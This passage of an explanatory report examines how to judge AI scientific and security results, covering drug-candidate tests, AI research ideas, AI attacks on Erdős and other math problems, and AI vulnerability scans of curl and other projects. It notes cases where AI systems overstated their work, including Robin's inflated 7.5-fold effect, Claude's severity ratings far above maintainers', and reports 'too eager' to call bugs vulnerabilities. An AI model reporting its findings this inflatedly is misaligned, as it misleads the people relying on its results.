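| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Top-ranked targets | Experts | 3 | 2 |
| Robin, first round | 30 | Top of the AI ranking | 5 | At least 1 |
| Robin, second round | A new list | Researchers | 10 | At least 1 |

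The paper reports the leukemia tests almost completely. It names all eight drugs tested singly, including the four that had little or no effect, and reports on seven drug combinations, including some in which the drugs counteracted each other in one type of cell. A reader can therefore calculate a hit rate for the drugs tested, but not for the 25 top-ranked candidates that the oncologists did not select.

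The experiments used TK6, a line of non-leukemia cells, as a comparison to help show whether a drug attacks leukemia cells in particular. Whether KIRA6, the one success in the second test, does so depends on the type of leukemia. It halved growth in the most sensitive leukemia line at 10 nanomolar but needed 180 nanomolar to do the same in TK6, an 18-fold difference that the paper emphasizes. But two of the other three leukemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 slowed TK6 at lower doses than it slowed those two lines. KIRA6 therefore counts as a hit if a drug only has to slow some leukemia cells, but not if it has to spare other cells in most cases.

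TK6 also can't show how well the drugs were chosen. Judging that would require testing other drugs, chosen at random or by oncologists without the system. If 20% of such drugs worked, three or more successes in five would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and if 40% worked, about 32% of the time. A 40% rate is conceivable for drugs that oncologists pick because of known effects on the disease. Doctors had already tried binimetinib, the most potent of the three successes in the first test, in patients with relapsed leukemia, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist proposed it for a different group of patients.

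Co-Scientist had one test in which nobody had to choose from its list of hypotheses. Microbiologists asked it how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, a question they had already answered but not published. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. This is stronger evidence about the ranking than a result for a drug that experts chose from the list, but it comes from a single question.

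Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used their AI system, Robin, to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested 30 existing drugs that might do this. A language model ranked the drugs, and the researchers tested the top five. Because the AI ranking determined which drugs they tested, this first round was a more direct test of the system than the leukemia experiments. Robin then used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. In both rounds, they compared each drug with the solvent alone.

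The ranking model had learned its criteria from experts. On average, 7.25 of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with the 3.3 expected from choosing ten of the 30 at random. The model therefore enriched for drugs that experts prefer by a factor of about 2.2, but this doesn't show that the drugs experts prefer actually work.

Robin's literature search had found a paper reporting that Y-27632, the best drug in the first round, improved debris clearance in cells from human donors, so it had a better chance of success than a new hypothesis. The best drug in the second round, ripasudil, is a Japanese glaucoma drug that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. The two successes are therefore closer to one confirmed idea than to two independent hits. The preprint's list of drugs and doses contains 21 compounds, but the two rounds it describes account for 16, so the hit rate is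 hard to calculate from the text.

Robin's analysis initially found that ripasudil increased debris clearance 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Later coverage gives Robin's figure as 1.89. Both analyses found an effect, but anyone who ranked drugs by Robin's initial figure would have greatly overestimated ripasudil. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Nature* version adds confirmation in primary human cells, which are closer to the living eye than the cell line used in the first experiments. Neither drug has yet been shown to help patients with the disease.

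### Research ideas before and after experts carried them out

Experts chose most of the candidates in these laboratory tests by reading about them. An experiment on research ideas suggests that such judgments can be poor predictors. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Each received a random idea from their preferred topics, without knowing its source. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts, who also didn't know the sources, reviewed the papers.

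Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored the same ideas on paper. The table gives average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas began with a clear lead but finished behind the human ideas. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, and the difference between the drops is too large to attribute to chance. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The lead is not significant when the scores for each idea are averaged.

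The winner's curse is unlikely to explain the drop, because nobody selected the ideas for this experiment by their high scores. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related, and the AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting after it. Si and colleagues studied one branch of computer science and a model from 2024, so newer systems may do better. But the weak relationship suggests that experts who pick five drugs from a list of 30 may not be picking the best five.

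Benchmarks still often evaluate only the written idea. In *AlphaIdeaBench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model score research proposals on 12 criteria, including whether the plan would work within a stated budget. They checked the model's novelty scores against reviews of 600 published papers. On a five-point scale, its scores for new problems and new methods were within one point of the reviewers' scores on 94% to 97% of papers. The average score was close to 3, so a program that always answered 3 would also come within one point of every score from 2 to 4. Nobody compared the feasibility scores with human judgments or carried out the proposals.

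### Random choices from the full list

When experts choose which candidates to test, the enrichment factor of the whole process is the product of two others:

(hit rate of tested candidates / base rate) = (hit rate of the AI list / base rate) × (hit rate of tested candidates / hit rate of the AI list)

Suppose that 5% of the drugs in a library work, and that experts choose drugs to test from an AI system's list and find that 45% of them work, an enrichment factor of 9. If 15% of the drugs on the list would have worked, the system and the experts each tripled the hit rate. If only 5% would have worked, the system contributed nothing and the experts' choices account for the whole improvement. Results for the tested drugs alone can't distinguish between these cases.

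Testing the whole list would settle the question. For Co-Scientist's first leukemia test, this would have meant testing 25 more drugs. If the list is too long to test in full, a laboratory can test a random sample of it alongside the experts' favorites. It can estimate the base rate by testing a random sample from the library. Also testing drugs chosen by experts who haven't seen the AI list would show whether the system improves on standard practice. The people who run and analyze the experiment shouldn't know which group a drug belongs to, since the two analyses of ripasudil show how much a result can depend on the analyst.

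These groups need to be much larger than the ones in the published tests. A laboratory would need about 62 candidates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 30% and 10%. That would be a heavy burden for research ideas that take 100 hours each. Robin's cell test uses 96-well plates, so two groups of 62 drugs, each tested three times, would fill about four plates.

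## Records of large AI searches in mathematics

A mathematics team can try a model on hundreds of open problems in a week, whereas a laboratory can test only a few of an AI system's hypotheses. Outsiders seldom learn how many problems the team tried. Tao calls this reporting bias one of the biggest obstacles to estimating how often AI tools succeed. People whose tool makes no progress on a problem have little reason to report it, and such reports spread less widely than reports of success.

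Suppose 50 groups each give a model 20 open problems, and it solves 1% of them. About nine groups will have a success to announce, and nobody will hear from the other 41. The model will seem far better than it is, even if every announcement is accurate.

Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom summarize, he complained that developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. Announcements can also leave out how much people helped and how closely the proof follows earlier work.

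Tao started a community list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems and attached several warnings to it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* explains that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier problems, so one may have stayed open for 50 years even though people made very little effort to solve it. The list also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because people rarely report failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a separate database of attempts at the problems, which shows success rates of 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

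### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took Tao's advice and prominently reported the failures of an entire search in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. From December 2 to 9, 2025, they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. They had too few experts to read 700 answers, so they used Aletheia's built-in verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, to select 212 for human review.

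Human mathematicians then graded these 212 answers. Most of those who did the first round were not specialists in the relevant fields. They worked quickly, at the risk of some wrong judgments, and narrowed the set to 27 answers for specialists to study closely. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Five of those 13 answers seemed to be new, and the other eight were to problems that already had solutions in the literature.

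| Denominator | Technically correct (63) | Answered the intended question (13) | Apparently new (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 problems | 9.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 200 gradable answers | 31.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| 63 technically correct answers | 100% | 21% | 8% |
| 13 answers to the intended question | | 100% | 38% |

An announcement could truthfully have reported that 31.5% of Aletheia's answers were correct, or that it found something new on 0.7% of the 700 problems. Even the 0.7% is generous, because three of the five new results settle only one part of a multi-part problem. Aletheia fully solved two open problems, or 0.3% of the 700, and one of those solutions follows immediately from published results.

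More than two-thirds of the answers that passed the AI verifier and could be graded were flawed. People had to grade about 15 answers for each one that addressed the intended question, and 40 for each new result. The team could not read the 488 answers the verifier rejected, so it is unknown how many of those, if any, were correct.

The new results were also modest. The team judged that none of the five merited a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The best is probably the solution to problem 1051, which Feng and colleagues describe as "slightly non-trivial". Mathematicians later generalized it with help from AI and wrote a research paper about it. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

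### Correct answers to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers were mathematically meaningless because they relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. That reading often made the problem trivial. The usual cause was a term with more than one accepted definition. Bloom's website specifies its definitions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. For example, mathematicians can combine two sequences by additive or Dirichlet convolution, and a problem that is hard with one may be easy with the other. In other cases, a condition was missing from the website or from Erdős's own statement of the problem.

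Each of these answers proves a theorem, but the claim that it solves Erdős's problem is false. Counting all 63 as successes would exaggerate Aletheia's competence, since a mathematician who solved a decades-old problem in two lines would suspect a misreading and check the definitions. Counting only 13 is somewhat harsh, because the team withheld the definitions Aletheia needed.

Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem in Problem 75. The website had copied the statement accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then told the team that Erdős's own wording was flawed. The solution is evidence of mathematical skill, though it is of little use to anyone who wanted the intended problem solved.

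A proof in Lean would not have prevented any of this, because Lean checks whichever reading of the problem someone has written down. AlphaProof Nexus had to solve two density problems twice for the same reason.

### Solutions that already existed

In the last stage of the Aletheia project, the team checked whether anyone had already solved each problem and whether each answer addressed the intended question. This took longer than checking the proofs. Before this stage, the team counted nine new solutions instead of five, and substantially more than 13 meaningful correct answers. Both counts fell further when outside experts saw the solutions, because of questions about earlier work, not mistakes in the proofs.

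Unlike checking a proof, searching for earlier solutions has no definite end, and an earlier solution may not mention the problem. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors apparently didn't realize that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. The team therefore treats its count of new results as an upper bound, and thinks it quite likely that people had also found the remaining solutions but hadn't considered them worth publishing.

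Of the eight known solutions, Aletheia found five in the literature. It produced the other three itself, and people later found earlier solutions to the same problems. An independent rediscovery adds little to mathematics, but it is as good evidence of competence as a new proof of the same difficulty.

It is hard to establish that Aletheia found the three solutions independently. Feng and colleagues searched the logs of its reasoning and found no sign that it had copied them, but it could have absorbed them during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Aletheia's counterexample for problem 397 illustrates this risk. A combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later found the same counterexample. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. If that test was in the training data of both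 systems, their agreement is weak evidence of either one's ability.

Unpublished work can raise the same doubt. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI describes learning that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem about fluids. OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The published proofs differ significantly, so copying is unlikely.

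Even expert judgments of novelty are provisional. The Decoder quotes Tao calling GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Feng and colleagues later listed 281 among the problems that AI had solved but that turned out to have solutions in the literature already. Tao had judged the proof "rather different" from earlier ones, so the argument may be new even though the result is not.

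In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney found one of them by asking ChatGPT for references, then worked with Mark Sellke of OpenAI to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Over the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, mostly through literature searches.

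Finding existing solutions in the literature saves other people from working on solved problems, and recognizing an old theorem under different terminology takes skill. But these finds show competence at searching the literature, so a count of problems that AI has solved by proving something new should not include them.

### Ten results from an unknown number of problems

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, reported results that were new and much more important. An internal version of the model Astra disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, a longstanding claim about when an algebraic structure determines the group it came from. It also proved new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI had chosen problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. People prepared the manuscripts with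 the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each result.

OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and did not disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed the omission immediately. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumor with no named source that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%.

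OpenAI put the cost of finding the ten solutions at about $2,000 in total, or $200 each. (Willison took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem.) OpenAI did not report how many problems the model tried. If the model had tried 20 problems and spent $200 on each, its success rate would have been 50% and each success would have cost $400. If it had tried 500 at the same cost per problem, its success rate would have been 2% and each success would have cost $10,000.

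In OpenAI's next large release, a model stronger than Astra produced publishable results on only about 9% of the problems the company gave it. If the August problems were comparably hard, Astra's rate was probably lower.

### The 4,000 problems of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, organized into 372 groups. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had given its internal model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

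Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They also found that 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The last column below assumes that the model also spent three hours on each problem it failed to solve.

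| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems | ChatGPT Pro hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% | 32 |
| Problem fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% | 51 |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% | 77 |

Some of the Lean proofs may cover special cases, so the last two rows can't be combined. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro cost $100 to $1,000. At that rate, each published result would have cost about $1,000 to $11,000, including failures. The true figure could be outside that range, because the model may have stopped early on hopeless problems or run longest on them.

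Less than 24 hours after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10 another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Together these are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that is a minimum for the error rate because it counts only errors found within four days. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to work through the release (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

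The citations also needed work. OpenAI promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. Mathematicians have yet to trace the sources of these proofs, and some of the 372 may turn out to be rediscoveries, as happened with Aletheia. Rediscovery is more likely for obscure problems than for famous ones, which specialists watch closely.

**Human help.** OpenAI reports that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt, so they are better evidence of the model's own competence than the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. For that project, OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. After the agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used a coding agent to pass useful ideas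 between groups.

The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of the whole effort's 300 billion output tokens, so counting all the problems more than doubles the number of tokens used to get that success. The failures on the other Millennium problems are hard to interpret because OpenAI withdrew agents from them before they had finished.

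### Why 9% and not 45%?

Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with an earlier rate of 45% from OpenAI, which they source to a social media post. Neither OpenAI's October release page nor its Navier–Stokes announcement mentions the 45%, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The difference is too large to be chance, since a 45% rate on 4,000 problems would have produced about 1,800 results.

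The most likely explanation is that the two rates come from different lists. A model that solves 45% of one kind of problem and 5% of a harder kind would solve 9% of a list with one easier problem for every nine harder ones. Large differences between lists are common. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that AlphaProof Nexus resolved 2.5% of its Erdős statements but 9% of conjectures about integer sequences (44 of 492). The October results include apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, its rate on that list was 18%, twice the overall rate.

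A larger budget for each problem could also have raised the earlier rate, as could a looser definition of success.

### What Lean proofs leave to the denominator

A theorem with a valid Lean proof is true even if the model failed on a million others, so judging its truth requires no correction for the number of problems tried. In the formula for precision, a checker that never accepts a false candidate gives a precision of 100% at any base rate. By contrast, a gene that stands out in a scan of 100,000 may be a fluke.

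People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, and Leech and colleagues noted on October 10 that nobody had yet done so for the release as a whole. The risk of a mismatch varies widely between problems. One of the October results proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mistake. Formalizing an ambiguous sentence from an old paper by Erdős is much riskier, as the 50 meaningless answers show.

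For the 216 results (58%) without a complete Lean proof, the number of problems tried still affects how many results are likely to be false. Suppose the model wrote a flawed proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve, and 1% of those proofs passed OpenAI's other checks. About 36 of the 216 results would then be false. If 0.1% passed, about four would be false. Had OpenAI tried only 400 problems, the same checks would have let through almost no false results.

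Errors could also spread from one result to another. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. Unless Lean has checked all three, an error in either of those results could undermine the proof.

Like GPT-6 Astra's proofs, the Lean-checked proofs are unlikely to be the result of guessing. Only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a model might occasionally find by trying many candidates. Most of the others are proofs or disproofs of general statements. One such proof shows that the model has some competence, but not how reliable it is.

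To judge the model's next proof, a reader needs to know the model's precision (the share of its submitted proofs that are correct), and OpenAI's count of 4,000 problems doesn't include it. The model may have submitted no proof for the 3,600 failures, or a confident false proof for each. The solve rate would be the same, but in the second case a mathematician without Lean would have to reject about ten false proofs for every published result. Feng and colleagues do report such figures for Aletheia, whose verifier passed 137 flawed answers and 63 correct ones.

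The chance that the model will solve at least one of 20 new problems is 33% at the 2% rate of the August rumor, 86% at 9.3%, and almost 100% at 45%. With 4,000 problems, the sampling error in the 9.3% is only about one percentage point either way. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether the new problems resemble those on OpenAI's list.

Forecasting success on a single problem is even harder, because the same 9.3% could come from a model like the specialist in the earlier comparison or from one like the coin-flipper. Repeated runs would distinguish the two, but outsiders had no access to the model in October. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI continued, arguing that such tests help it develop better tools for scientists, and said it was working to release the model responsibly.

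## Records of AI vulnerability searches and bug reports

OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems its model tried in October, but not how many false proofs the model wrote. In the largest public record of an AI search for software flaws, by contrast, outside firms have checked thousands of the findings for Anthropic. Those checks give some idea of the findings' precision, but nobody knows how many flaws the models missed.

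### What the 90.6% covers

In early 2026 Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on May 22, reports that the scan found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

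The 90.6% precision therefore covers only findings that the model rated serious and that somebody had already checked. It excludes the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, and 4,450 rated serious that nobody had checked yet.

Anthropic extended the results to the whole group, predicting nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities (62.4% of 6,202). This extrapolation is sound if the 1,752 checked findings resemble the other 4,450, as a random sample would. The sampling error would then be only about one percentage point. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it picked the 1,752, and reviewers often have good reason to check some findings first, such as crashes that are easy to reproduce. With no assumption about the unchecked findings, anywhere from 26% to 97% of the 6,202 could be real.

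Later figures make the extension more believable. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates of all severities on its public dashboard, including some from other Claude models. The firms had still reviewed only 6,376, about one in six, and judged 6,009 (94.2%) of those real. If those reviewed include all the May cases, about 96% of the findings reviewed since then were judged real, so precision didn't fall as the firms worked through the list.

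Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the true-positive rate to include duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which are bugs that maintainers are unlikely to repair, perhaps because no attacker can normally reach the faulty code. In November some of the dashboard's totals fell, mainly because Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. There are therefore fewer distinct flaws than valid findings.

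None of these percentages measures recall. Suppose that 5,600 of the 6,202 serious findings are real and distinct. The scan's recall would be 56% if the projects contain 10,000 such flaws and 5.6% if they contain 100,000, but its precision would be about 90% either way. Comparing independent scans, as in capture-recapture, could give a rough estimate of how many flaws were missed, but Anthropic's totals don't show how much its scans overlapped.

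Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Once the details of a finding are public, anyone can check them against its fingerprint, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding after adding it to the ledger. But in November the ledger had only 7,349 entries, while there were 37,966 candidates. Outsiders can't use it to recalculate the 94.2%, because it doesn't have to include findings that the firms rejected.

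### One in five at curl

curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reports that Mythos found "a single low severity problem" in its first scan. Stenberg never got direct access to the model. Someone else ran the scan on about 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report on May 6.

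The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed one. Three described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

With only five cases, the 95% interval for the share that curl would confirm runs from under 1% to about 72%. Even the top of that range is below 90.6%, and if the true rate were 90.6%, one or no confirmations in five would happen only about once in 2,800 times. But Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and people noticed curl's result partly because it was so poor. If 1,000 projects had each received five reports, the chance that at least one did this badly would be about 30%.

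Heavy auditing could also explain the low share. Before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl within about ten months, on top of years of fuzzing and paid audits. Fewer remaining flaws mean a lower base rate, which lowers the same scanner's precision. A precision of 90.6% corresponds to odds of 9.6 to 1, so it would drop to 49% in a project with one-tenth of the base rate. It would drop to 20% if the base rate were about 39 times lower.

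That is hard to believe of curl, because people kept finding flaws in it. By June 12, according to Stenberg's weekly report, the next release had eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting to be announced. An engineer from Trail of Bits found one of them during a week spent on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models. That week's work produced 22 issues. Later in the year, Stenberg put the number of vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 at 81.

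These later finds also suggest that the Mythos scan had low recall. Stenberg, in *Approaching zero bugs?*, saw no sign that newly reported vulnerabilities in curl were getting younger, so most of the eighteen were probably already in the code when Mythos scanned it a few weeks earlier. If all of them were, Mythos found about one in eighteen.

Like curl, Firefox is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, but Mozilla still found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla had its own access to the model and could run it repeatedly, whereas curl received the results of a single scan. Mythos therefore found few vulnerabilities in curl partly because it was used so little there.

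### When a real bug is not a vulnerability

A much larger batch arrived in November. curl had joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects and sends them the results, and it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts, shown here beside those from May:

| curl's verdict | May (Mythos Preview) | November (OSS Scanner) |
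|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

Only 11% of the November reports described a vulnerability, but 91% described a real defect. The 91% is close to the true-positive rates on Anthropic's dashboard. That may be a coincidence, but much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic and curl probably comes from what each counts as a hit. A security firm checks whether the flaw exists and can be reproduced. The maintainers also consider whether it could harm anyone who uses the program as documented, and they know far more about how people use it.

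curl's standard was also rising. The team had decided to treat more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs, so some of the 36 might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call something a vulnerability. One of the four worthless reports was worse than useless, because it had the problem backwards and its proposed repair would have created the vulnerability that it warned about.

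A single finding can matter more than all of these. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a high-severity memory flaw in how curl handles HTTP/2, a common web protocol. curl had published only two other vulnerabilities of that severity since 2021, and the team moved its next release forward by two weeks. The Mythos report in May had covered HTTP/2 and listed no memory flaws. If the flaw was already in the code, the Mythos scan missed the most serious vulnerability curl fixed all year.

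### curl's reports before and after the bounty

Projects that accept reports from anyone can measure precision without relying on an AI company's account. curl is especially useful because, under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes every report it has handled, valid or not.

In 2024, about 15% to 16% of the reports to curl described a real vulnerability. The share then fell as people submitted many AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. curl paid for valid reports from April 2019 until the end of January 2026, and Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards.

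Bug bounties pay for valid reports and don't penalize invalid ones. curl paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $11 to the sender. That was a poor return when a report took a day to write, but a language model can write one in a minute. The maintainers may still need an hour to reject it.

The reports improved from March. By April, Stenberg found that the confirmed share had returned to its 2024 level or slightly above, and that many of the other reports described real bugs. The improvement is hard to attribute to the end of the bounty, because models were getting better at the same time and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him that they saw the same trend. curl had also moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub in January and back on March 1 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl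 security moves again*).

The workload can grow considerably even when the percentage of confirmed reports is stable. In late May, curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, or more than one a day. If the confirmed share was about the same, confirmed reports and those that turned out not to be vulnerabilities had both risen four- to fivefold. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on reports and worried about his colleagues' health.

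The team accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July, and from October 26 it asked people to submit anything of low or medium severity as a public issue, where outsiders could help. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed gives attackers more time to exploit it, but Stenberg accepted that risk in order to share the work. He estimated that over 90% of recent submissions could quickly be judged less than high severity.

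### Elastic's triage agent

The software company Elastic kept its bug bounty program and automated the first reading of reports. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* states that the program received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading them all would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours.

Elastic's agent, built on Claude, assesses each report in eight stages. These include checking who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has equivalent access. A separate review then checks the assessment for mistakes. If the claim still looks plausible, the agent may try to reproduce it in an isolated copy of the software. The process costs about $2 for a typical report, and cost under $3,000 for the half-year's reports. A person still makes the final decision on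 each report.

The agent agreed with the human decision on 85% of 764 old reports. This is weak evidence of competence, because most reports to such programs are invalid and an agent that rejected everything would also score well.

Elastic also gives figures for a sample of 300 reports on which it tuned the agent. Accuracy rose from 75% to 84%, and precision from 52% to 68%. Even together, the final figures leave recall wide open, because it depends on how many of the reports people had accepted:

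| Share of reports that people accepted | Accepted reports that the agent would also accept | Accepted reports that it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 62% |
| 25% | 68% | 32% |
| 30% | 88% | 12% |

All three rows have an accuracy of 84% and a precision of 68%. In the top row, the agent would recommend rejecting most of the valid reports, while in the bottom row it would save a lot of work at little risk. Elastic doesn't give the share of accepted reports in the sample, so readers can't tell which row is closest to its results.

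Past human decisions may also be wrong. If an engineer once dismissed a real vulnerability and the agent dismisses it too, the test counts this as a success. Elastic built the historical acceptance rate of each type of vulnerability into the agent's rules, so that it requires more evidence for types that people have usually rejected. This is a sensible use of base rates, and Elastic found that it improved accuracy more than any other change. But if the engineers were too skeptical of some type of flaw, the agent will be too, and it will score well for agreeing with them.

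The test was probably easier than the agent's real work. Elastic tuned the rules on its full archive of 3,317 reports and doesn't mention excluding the 764 test reports. Older reports also came mostly from people, while an AI-written report can look equally thorough whether its claim is true or false. In more than 30% of assessments, early versions of the agent adopted the report's language without checking it.

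Elastic plans to publish the agent's accuracy on new reports. Those figures will also need careful interpretation, because the engineers now see the agent's verdict before they decide, and agreement could rise simply because they defer to it. Having some engineers judge a random sample of reports without seeing the verdict would avoid this.

### What a confirmed bug is worth

Severity ratings are meant to show which bugs matter, and the models' ratings are too high. Of the 1,587 serious findings that the firms judged real in May, 69% were still rated high or critical. Exact agreement on this batch was therefore at most 69%. Anthropic's earlier figure of 89% exact agreement came from only 198 reports.

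Maintainers disagreed with Claude's severity ratings even more. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and the project maintainers' ratings of the same ledger entries. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Part of the gap is a winner's curse, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings with the highest ratings, and those are more likely to be overrated. Even so, a user who relied on Claude's ratings would be misled.

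Garrity also doubted Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger had 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence because Anthropic withdraws an entry when somebody already knew about the bug, or when an edit to the description creates a new entry, and neither means the finding was false.

Another way to judge a bug's importance is to check whether attackers have exploited it. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, combined two lists of vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, or 1.3%. The rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 was 1.4%, and Garrity concludes that AI-discovered bugs are no more likely to be exploited than others.

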